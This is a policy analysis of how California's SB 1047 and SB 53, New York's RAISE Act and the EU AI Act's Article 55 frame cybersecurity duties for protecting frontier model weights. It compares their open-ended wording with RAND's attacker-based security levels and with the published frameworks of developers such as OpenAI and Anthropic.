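# Cybersecurity duties in frontier AI laws that set no attacker standard

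## Open-ended security duties and attacker tiers

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and all of these rules include a cybersecurity duty. The main concern is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

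Four texts contain a cybersecurity duty but don't specify how strong an attacker the developer must be able to stop. They are SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed; SB 53, the narrower California law that followed it; New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), whose first version was replaced before it took effect; and Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which binds providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE do mention a kind of attacker. SB 1047 refers to advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled, well-resourced attackers who pursue one target over a long time and often work for a state. The first version of RAISE refers to sophisticated actors.

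SB 1047 would have required "reasonable" protection, and Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of it. The weight-security clause of SB 53 uses neither "appropriate" nor "adequate". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. The clause doesn't specify how capable those people might be or how well the developer's practices must work.

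The dates matter when comparing the texts because one never became law and another is not yet in force. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives the date Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the month it took effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the date the New York law takes effect.

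| Text | Status in December 2026 | Attacker mentioned | Attacker tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Advanced persistent threats | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Only "internal or external parties" | None |
| RAISE Act, first text (New York) | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; the final text replaced it in March 2026 | Sophisticated actors | None |
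| RAISE Act, final text (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No sophisticated attacker | None |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Has applied since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | None | None |

Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. It goes further than the other two state laws by requiring independent third-party audits, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes. Congress has not enacted a comprehensive federal framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because they all rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

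### What a thief gets with the weights

A language model consists of its weights, which are a very large set of numbers, and its architecture, a much shorter description of how to combine them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) explained that the weights are the part worth stealing because they condense everything that went into training: the data, the algorithmic improvements, and the computing, which RAND put at thousands of processor-years for OpenAI's GPT-4. Estimates put the training cost at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

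A thief who has the weights can skip all of that. He still needs the architecture, but it is harder to keep secret than the weights, and he may be able to infer it from their structure. He also needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

Most of a developer's protections against misuse run on its own servers, where it can filter and log customers' requests and close the accounts of people who ask for help with a weapon. These filters, logs and account bans do not apply to a stolen copy running on the thief's machines. The copy keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can keep training the model until it no longer refuses. The developer also cannot recall the copy or patch it. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, similarly observed that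 when anyone may download a model's weights, local use limits the capacity to monitor misuse, compared with access through a developer's interface. Theft has the same effect, without the developer's consent. RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it relied on concern models from Meta and Mistral.

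Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of numbers, and few uses of a model require anyone to read the whole file. A developer can therefore keep the weights in a small number of places and watch for large transfers. How much effort this takes depends on who the attacker is.

### Two ways to write the duty

An insurer covering a jeweller's stock can require an adequate safe, or it can require one that a burglar with a crowbar, a hammer and an electric drill cannot open in thirty minutes. If the policy specifies the tools and the time, a laboratory can give those tools to a technician, time the attempt and report the result before any burglary takes place, so the jeweller knows what to buy. If the policy requires only an adequate safe, the jeweller has to guess what that means, and the question may stay open until a burglar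 has emptied the safe and the two sides argue about whether it was good enough.

A security duty that specifies the attacker can fail to cover other attackers. Suppose an insurance policy requires a jeweller's safe to resist burglars with certain tools, and a cutting torch isn't among them. The jeweller can comply and still lose the diamonds to a thief with a torch. The list also becomes outdated as tools improve, until somebody rewrites it. A requirement that the safe be "adequate" can adapt without a rewrite, because a safe that was adequate thirty years ago may no longer be, and one that is adequate for watches may be too weak for diamonds.

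An open-ended security duty is a legal duty to protect something "reasonably", "appropriately" or "adequately", with no stated attacker and no list of controls. An attacker tier is a defined level of attacker skill and resources that the security must withstand. Legislators can also prescribe specific controls. An inspector can check these quickly, but cannot tell from the list alone which attackers they will stop.

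RAND found the same tension in the frameworks that security professionals use. General ones, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own requirements. Companies can then arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of robust security. RAND thought this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, where a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem where its security has broad effects on society. The theft of a model that can help with an attack on the public has such effects, since much of the loss falls on people who had no say in the developer's security budget. RAND also warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw a security team's attention away from its own weak points and towards a fixed set of requirements.

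### The RAND security levels

RAND's own proposal leans prescriptive and starts from the attacker. It sorts hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity" and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. The figures below are upper bounds for one operation against one target.

| Level | Attacker it answers to | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
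| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some professional skill, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but significant access |
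| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Mentioning a kind of attacker does not set a tier. In the table, state services appear in both SL4 and SL5, whose budgets differ by a factor of a hundred. A developer told to consider advanced persistent threats knows that these include state hackers, but not whether it must withstand one of the operations that a leading service can run more than a hundred times a year (SL4) or one of the handful it gives top priority (SL5).

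To match controls to attackers, RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from governments and frontier AI companies. It collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in, and scored how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed each protective measure at the lowest level of its scale whose attacker scored above 1 for the method the measure counters, and adjusted the placements after further rounds of expert comment. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state-level operations, so a company that plans only for criminals can ignore eight methods that a company planning for a foreign intelligence service must counter. Because the choice of attacker determines much of the list of controls, a law that does not specify an attacker leaves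 the controls open as well.

SL1 is ordinary commercial security, with multifactor authentication and access logs. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops, and outsiders test the defences. Its threat model leaves out the company's own staff, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 addresses that risk by letting employees work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave. At SL5, except for production use, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

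Even so, no level guarantees security. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attacker, and for SL2 and SL4 the definition covers only "most" of the operations in question. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND also noted, when it explained its scores, that the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. If a statute required SL4, a successful theft by a state service would not by itself prove that the developer had failed to meet it.

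RAND did not write its scale for legislators to copy. It called its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and left open which models need which level. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed in principle about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A duty set at SL2 or SL3 would therefore have had a fair amount of expert agreement behind it, while one set at SL5 would have required security that RAND judged impossible to achieve in 2024.

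There is little public evidence of where developers stand on the scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories had just about finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker noted that the companies do not publish this, so the estimate is one person's informed guess.

### Revisions of the scale since 2024

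In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprinted the five attacker classes and five security levels unchanged, and gave the levels for weights new labels, WSL1 to WSL5. It added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. Someone can pass on such knowledge in a short conversation or read it off a screen, so these levels rely on dividing it among separate groups of staff. Both scales use the same attacker classes, but a developer may aim at different levels for different assets, as in the report's example of a company that pursues WSL4 for its weights and stays at ISL2 for its insights.

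The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from frontier laboratories, published a first draft standard for the top level in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps RAND's attacker of 1,000 people and $1 billion and sets requirements that build on NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls. Under the draft, model weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that each occupy a single building. A physical limit on the bandwidth leaving an enclave is meant to keep the weights in even if every other measure fails, and any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. Besides theft, the draft covers sabotage and loss of access, and it protects research, software, inputs and outputs in addition to weights.

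In both documents the attacker definitions stayed the same while the controls and the protected assets changed. Two years is a short period to judge by, and RAND wrote the original scale and one of the two revisions. Still, the definitions describe operations "comparable to" a given number of people and a given budget, which helps them last because an attacker who acquires better tools moves up a class and the class doesn't need rewriting.

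The task force behind the draft standard wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The first version of the standard mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The task force does not claim in the draft that SL5 is attainable, and it leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against attackers at that level without classified contracts or new legal powers. If companies need either of these, a developer could not meet a statutory SL5 duty without the government's help.

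## California's SB 1047: reasonable protection, including against advanced persistent threats

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million, and some models fine-tuned from them.

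Section 22603(a)(1) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before it began to train a covered model. These had to prevent unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe changes to it after training, and they had to cover any copies and modified versions the developer controlled. They also had to be "appropriate in light of the risks" that came with the model, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

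### "Reasonable" and "appropriate"

The bill does not define "reasonable". Elsewhere it uses "reasonable care", which the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. This is the ordinary test of negligence law. Applied to security, this test leaves room for considering cost and feasibility, since even a careful company cannot install a defence that nobody knows how to build.

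The bill lists four considerations for deciding whether a developer used reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol, the document in which it had to set out how it managed the model's risks;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risk of critical harm.

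None of these factors concerns the strength of the attacker. They apply to "reasonable care", while the security clause refers to reasonable "protections", so it is unclear whether they governed the clause. A court might well have used them anyway, and the comparison with other developers could then have decided many disputes. If most frontier laboratories were still working towards RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, a laboratory at that level could have argued that it was doing as much as its peers.

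The word "appropriate" ties the duty to how dangerous the model is. The bill addressed "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model that could help cause such harm would need stronger protection than one that could not, even if both cost the same to train. The developer had to make this judgement before training, when it could only forecast the model's abilities, so the bill also required it to re-evaluate its protections every year.

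The words "reasonable" and "appropriate" can require different levels of protection. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, the appropriate protection might be more than any company can achieve, but the developer could argue that "reasonable" requires only what is achievable.

### How the bill defines an advanced persistent threat

The bill defines an advanced persistent threat (APT) as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that allow it to create opportunities for itself through several kinds of attack, including cyber, physical and deceptive ones. It usually aims to establish and extend a presence in an organisation's computer systems so that it can extract information, disrupt important work, or be in a position to do either later.

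This definition helps explain the clause's list of protections. An attacker may bribe an employee or pose as a contractor, and a firewall does little to stop that. Administrative protections, such as background checks and limits on who may approve access, address this kind of deception, while physical protections address break-ins. A developer with excellent software security but an unguarded server room would have struggled to show that it had taken APTs seriously.

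The bill's definition of an advanced persistent threat closely follows one that NIST had used for more than a decade. NIST's definition adds that the attacker pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts to the defender's efforts to resist it, and is determined to keep up the level of interaction it needs. The bill omits this part, which contains most of the meaning of "persistent". An attacker that made a single well-funded attempt could therefore fall within the bill's definition, though it would fit NIST's poorly.

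The omission makes it harder to work out how much security the clause required. Unlike RAND's attacker classes, NIST's definition gives no figures for staff, budget or duration, but it does describe a long campaign by an opponent that adapts. The bill's definition includes no figures and doesn't mention a long campaign. Its "significant resources" could describe a criminal group with $1 million or a state service with $1 billion. The bill also mentions "other sophisticated actors" without defining them, so the clause could still cover an attacker that fell short of the APT definition.

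### How the clause changed between February and August 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill. The version Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), already contained "appropriate", the APT definition and the closing phrase about sophisticated actors, but not "reasonable". It explicitly required the protections to prevent the theft, accidental release and "escape" of model weights from the developer's custody. The duty was narrower, applying only to models for which the developer could not rule out hazardous capabilities in advance.

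The introduced version also required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from NIST, industry best practices, and guidance from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that the Division's guidance could include more specific requirements under the developers' duties. The Division could therefore have used guidance to add the attacker tier that the security clause lacked, without new legislation, and developers would have had to follow it.

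The Senate analysis omits APTs from its summary of the security duty, and its criticism is of the bill's language in general. It notes that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law but appears in so many of the bill's provisions that the bill might be hard to interpret. It calls for "concrete benchmarks and standards" to give developers clear direction and let prosecutors hold them to it. Wiener held that the definition of covered guidance was intentionally open-ended, because nobody could yet specify all the appropriate guidelines in a field that would keep changing.

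The security clause was unchanged in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended on 5 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, prints the committee's amendments in full. The amendments removed the clause's words about theft and escape of weights and extended it to modified versions of a model. They abolished the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, so the security duty applied to every covered model. They also replaced the duty to implement guidance with a duty to consider it.

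The committee explained why it abolished the exemption but not why it rewrote the security clause. It did not discuss the APT phrase in its commentary and, like the Senate, left the phrase out of its summary of the bill. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. Removing the words about weights probably changed little, because a thief who copies the weights has gained unauthorized access to the model. The bill also still required developers to report the theft of weights as a safety incident.

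In August, Wiener amended the bill again after talks with industry. He said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, TechRepublic reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the changes. They abolished the Frontier Model Division, gave its task of issuing safety guidance to the existing Government Operations Agency, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

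The security clause gained the word "reasonable" around this time, most likely on 19 August, though Calvin's overview does not mention the clause. A critic of the bill quoted a text from earlier in the summer that lacked the word. According to LexBlog, the only later amendments, on 22 August, appeared to concern just the membership of a supervisory board.

| Version of the clause | "Reasonable" | "Appropriate" | APT phrase | Mentions theft of weights | Duty towards outside guidance |
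|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implement |
| Amended, 5 June | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implement |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | No | Yes | Yes | No | Consider |
| Final, late August | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Consider |

The attacker language stayed the same in all of these versions, but the provisions around it became looser. The Senate committee had asked for concrete benchmarks in April, but by the end of August the clause had gained another flexible word and the state could no longer issue binding guidance on which attackers a developer had to stop.

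### Whether developers had to stop such an attacker or only take it into account

The phrase "including from advanced persistent threats" could modify either "risks" or the protections the clause required. If it modifies "risks", a developer had to count the risk from such attackers when deciding how much protection was appropriate. If it modifies the protections, the developer had to prevent unauthorized access by such attackers. A developer that had prepared its network against criminal gangs but concluded that it could not keep out a foreign intelligence service might have complied under the first reading, but not under the second.

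The grammar favours the more lenient reading, because "risks" is the closer word and "risks from" is a natural phrase. A strict duty to stop every APT would also leave "reasonable" and "appropriate" without effect. Legislators left such qualifiers out of other duties in the same section. For example, the next paragraph requires the developer to implement the capability to shut a model down promptly. According to the section-by-section summary, the bill "does not prescribe specific ways" to attain adequate cybersecurity.

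The lenient reading also avoids imposing a duty that developers could not have met. The definition of an advanced persistent threat sets no upper limit on the attacker's capability, so a duty to stop all such threats would have required SL5, which was out of reach in 2024.

There are good arguments that the clause requires developers to protect against advanced persistent threats (APTs), not just weigh the risk they pose. The clause uses the verb "prevent". If developers only had to weigh the risks, the mention of APTs would add little, since the risks associated with a powerful model already include theft by a foreign state. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every phrase some effect. Where legislators wanted developers only to consider something, they said so, as in the provision that a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and government guidance.

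Lawyers who summarised the bill for clients described the duty in different ways. The law firm A&O Shearman listed "ensuring safeguards against advanced persistent threats" among the requirements, which is close to a duty to stop them. The legal blog Inside Global Tech wrote that protections must be "reasonably designed" to prevent unauthorized access, which is a duty to make a sensible effort.

The most plausible interpretation is somewhere between the two, though closer to the lenient one. A developer could not have complied merely by writing a memo about foreign intelligence services. It needed protections that made sense against such attackers, in proportion to the model's risks and to what a careful company could do. But the clause did not specify how far those protections had to go. One company could have spent enough to slow a state service down and detect it, while another spent ten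 times as much to defeat most of its routine operations, and both could have argued that they had complied. The strict reading leaves a similar gap, because it would oblige the developer to stop APTs without specifying which ones, and the only consistent answer, all of them, was out of reach.

### The objection that no company can keep these attackers out

While the bill was on its way to the governor, a post on an effective altruism forum called the APT phrase the bill's "single biggest flaw". The post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, argued that no organisation can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of its network, because attackers can always exploit software and people. It cited break-ins to heavily fortified networks during the war between Russia and Ukraine. It also argued that a developer would depend on suppliers it does not control, and that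 the bill added one by requiring an annual outside audit. An attacker could break into the auditing firm and email the developer an infected attachment.

The critic also argued that a developer would face heavy penalties after a breach, while contract terms would protect the company that sold it the failed security software. The post quotes such terms from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The critic concluded that Congress should regulate software vendors before anyone regulates AI developers.

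The objection is right that no defence is perfect, but it wrongly assumes that a developer breaks the law under this clause whenever a sophisticated attacker gets in. One commenter on the post wrote that the clause does not impose strict liability, meaning liability regardless of fault, and that a developer whose protections were appropriate would not have violated it. Another wrote that the bill would fine laboratories for failing to implement protections, not for being compromised.

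The text that the critic quoted was also out of date. It lacks the word "reasonable", so the commenters could rely only on "appropriate". The final clause gave developers a second defence by including "reasonable", which directly addresses the critic's complaint, because a company does not act unreasonably by failing to do the impossible. The quoted text also lists orders to shut down or delete a model among the remedies. The August amendments had removed those orders and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

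The critic replied, more persuasively, that an investigation after a breach would almost certainly blame the laboratory. People who know that an attack succeeded can usually find a measure that would have stopped it, and they tend to think that the measure was obvious. If the law specifies no attacker, a developer can say that it took reasonable precautions, but it can't show that it met the required level of security, because the law sets no such level. Deleting the APT phrase would not have solved this problem, because the attacker would still have been unspecified. A stated attacker tier would have given developers the protection the critic wanted. For example, a company that could show it was secure against ten professionals with $1 million could defend its precautions if a state service with a hundred times that budget broke in.

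### The safety and security protocol

The bill did require one document in which a developer might have set its own tier. Before training, the developer had to implement a "written and separate" safety and security protocol alongside its cybersecurity protections. The protocol's main purpose was to keep the developer from producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had to include procedures for testing the model. It also had to describe in detail how the developer would fulfil its obligations under the bill, including the security clause.

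The protocol had to state its requirements objectively, with enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether anyone had broken them. A promise of "industry-leading security" would have been too vague, but the developer could have promised that no single employee could copy the weights, or that its security would withstand a defined attacker in an annual exercise. The bill let the developer choose what kind of requirements to set, so a list of controls that didn't mention attackers could have met this rule.

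The bill then required a developer to implement its protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the protocol each year. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full text on request. From 2026, its auditors would have checked its compliance. A developer that promised strong controls and skipped them would therefore have violated the bill, even if weaker controls would have counted as reasonable.

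However, a court could have found that a developer followed its protocol fully and still protected its model too weakly, because the security clause was a separate duty. The bill made the quality of the protocol relevant to reasonable care but "not conclusive". It also required the developer to assess, in its annual statement to the attorney general, the risk that its protocol would be insufficient to prevent critical harms. The protocol would have made security practices easier to check, but the bill would have left judges to decide, in a dispute, which attackers those practices had to stop.

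### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by the cost and scale of their training, regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

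In his veto message, Newsom mentioned national security but did not discuss the cybersecurity clause, advanced persistent threats or the theft of weights. The veto therefore does not show whether he found the security duty too vague, too strict or acceptable.

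## California's SB 53: publish security practices and follow them

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote many of its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own security practices and follow them, but it does not require any particular level of security.

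### How the duty works

SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish their security practices.

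A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. Most concern the dangers of the model itself, such as the thresholds at which its abilities could become catastrophic, the measures that reduce the risk, and the model's use inside the company. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfer by "internal or external parties".

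After publishing its framework, the developer must review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising the steps it took under the framework for that model.

None of these rules sets a minimum level of security, so a developer that describes weak practices and follows them has complied. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the July version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could lawfully disclose that it does nothing about a given risk.

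Two other parts of the law come close to setting a standard. In the Act's opening findings, the Legislature declares that safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This resembles SB 1047's "appropriate", but it creates no duty. The first of the ten matters a framework must cover is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A developer could use this part of its framework to adopt a recognised standard that specified an attacker, but it only has to describe its approach to such standards, not adopt any of them.

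The binding standard is whatever the developer wrote in its published framework. Suppose a framework states that two employees must approve every request for access to the model weights. If an engineer can open the file alone, the developer has broken the law, even if nobody has stolen anything. If the framework states only that the company manages access carefully, the same access may not violate the law.

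Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". This understates the duty to comply, which turns a published practice into an obligation, but it is fair for a framework that contains only intentions.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, including a large developer's statements about whether it has implemented and complied with its framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework. If a company's security team honestly but mistakenly believed that the two-person rule applied everywhere, the exemption might excuse the company's public assurances, but the company would still have failed to follow its framework, which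 the law penalises separately.

### How the attacker disappeared from the text

The Senate passed SB 53 in May 2025 by 37 votes to 0. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the Assembly's amendments added the duty to publish a safety framework. By July, when the Assembly's privacy committee analysed the bill, this duty included a security clause. The clause required developers to describe their cybersecurity practices "in specific detail" in a "safety and security protocol", the term SB 1047 had used. It did not mention APTs or use the words "reasonable" or "appropriate".

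The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, and its allies addressed standards in general, arguing that the bill would require companies to be transparent about their approaches and would not "prescribe specific technical standards". They added that the requirement to cover cybersecurity policies mirrored a recommendation in the working group's report. The clause therefore seems to come from a report about disclosure, although the bill's author also wrote SB 1047.

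This change of purpose largely explains why SB 53 omits SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats. In SB 1047, that phrase helped determine how much protection was appropriate. SB 53 does not require any level of protection, so its drafters had no level to match to the attacker. They could still have required each developer to state which attackers its practices should stop, since that would have been another disclosure requirement and not a technical standard.

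The bill changed again before the final vote, when the Assembly narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the amendments renamed the protocols "frontier AI frameworks" and simplified their disclosure requirements, removed the independent audits that were to begin in 2030, and exempted honest mistakes in public statements.

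The committee's summary of the September text replaces "in specific detail" with the looser "approaches" and adds "comply with", which the July summary lacked. The final law is therefore less demanding about what a developer writes, but more explicit that the developer must follow it. The Assembly passed it on 12 September by 45 votes to 7.

| Text | What the developer must do | Level of protection | Attacker mentioned |
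|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Implement protections | "Reasonable" and "appropriate" | Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Describe its practices "in specific detail", publish the description and implement it | None | "Internal or external parties" |
| SB 53, as enacted | Describe how it "approaches" its practices, publish the description, implement it and comply with it | None | "Internal or external parties" |

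Like the older clause in SB 1047, SB 53's clause covers more than hacking from outside. Its phrase "internal or external parties" also plainly includes employees, whom SB 1047's definition of an APT did not mention. A framework that described only firewalls would not address internal parties. In this one respect, the clause goes further than RAND's SL2, which leaves out a company's own staff.

The phrase "internal or external parties" covers every possible thief without singling out any. A teenager guessing passwords and a foreign intelligence service are both external parties. A developer can therefore describe defences against ordinary criminals, never mention states, and still have a good argument that it has covered external parties.

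### What developers have published

Most of the companies affected had published safety policies before the law required it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed the protection of model weights among their shared elements. Under SB 53, these companies could either use their existing policy as the legally binding framework or write a new document. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote a new one.

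OpenAI published its framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The security section promises "appropriate security mitigations" to protect assets such as model weights from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". It includes a list of measures, which OpenAI describes as non-exhaustive:

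- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, with continuous monitoring;
- multifactor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs;
- limits on who can reach the weights through internal software, and on how fast;
- screening and training of employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity;
- outside testing, including simulated attacks.

The section has a separate entry for insider threats but does not name any outside attacker or refer to a security level such as SL3. Encryption and approval by several people are definite commitments, and an investigator could check whether OpenAI keeps them. But the section says that grants of access to internal interfaces "may be monitored and logged", which OpenAI would satisfy whether or not it kept logs.

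SB 53's drafters left the word "appropriate" out of the security clause, but OpenAI put it in the document that the law makes binding, without specifying an attacker to judge it against. The listed measures don't make the standard clear, because they come from different levels of RAND's scale. Multifactor authentication and access logs belong to SL1, while limits on internal interfaces resemble the controls at SL3. Without knowing how strict those limits are, a reader cannot tell which class of attacker they would stop.

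Anthropic was the first major developer to announce its SB 53 compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework serves as its framework under SB 53 and covers, in Anthropic's words, "how we protect model weights". Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

Anthropic's voluntary policy was clearer about attackers. In 2025 it set a security standard for models above a certain level of danger that required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state.

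Anthropic's standard set an attacker tier, with an upper limit that a court could apply, but it was in a document that SB 53 does not make binding. Falling short of the standard would not by itself have broken the law, although a materially false claim to be meeting it might have violated the ban on misleading statements.

A developer could bind itself to such a tier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is sample text for a hypothetical company that wants to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code. In one passage, the company must meet RAND's SL3 goal before developing a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. METR paraphrases that goal as a duty to "prevent theft of model weights by most malicious attackers". METR does not present the text as its own recommendation, and it notes that the EU code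 does not prescribe the levels of risk or the measures attached to them. If a large developer published this passage in its framework, SB 53 would require the developer to follow it.

### The incentive to promise little

A developer has a legal reason not to publish which attackers its security is meant to stop. Two companies might have identical security, but one writes in its framework that its systems will keep out a criminal group with $1 million to spend, while the other writes that it applies appropriate, layered controls. If such a group steals the weights of both, the first company has to explain why it has not broken its framework, while the second can point to its controls. The first is also more exposed before any theft, because an employee who sees a failed security test can tell that the company isn't meeting its stated goal.

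Developers were already writing vague frameworks before SB 53 gave them this reason to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study found that vague commitments made the frameworks less useful for holding companies to account. It appeared in December 2025, a few weeks before the law took effect, so its scores provide a baseline for judging the law's effects.

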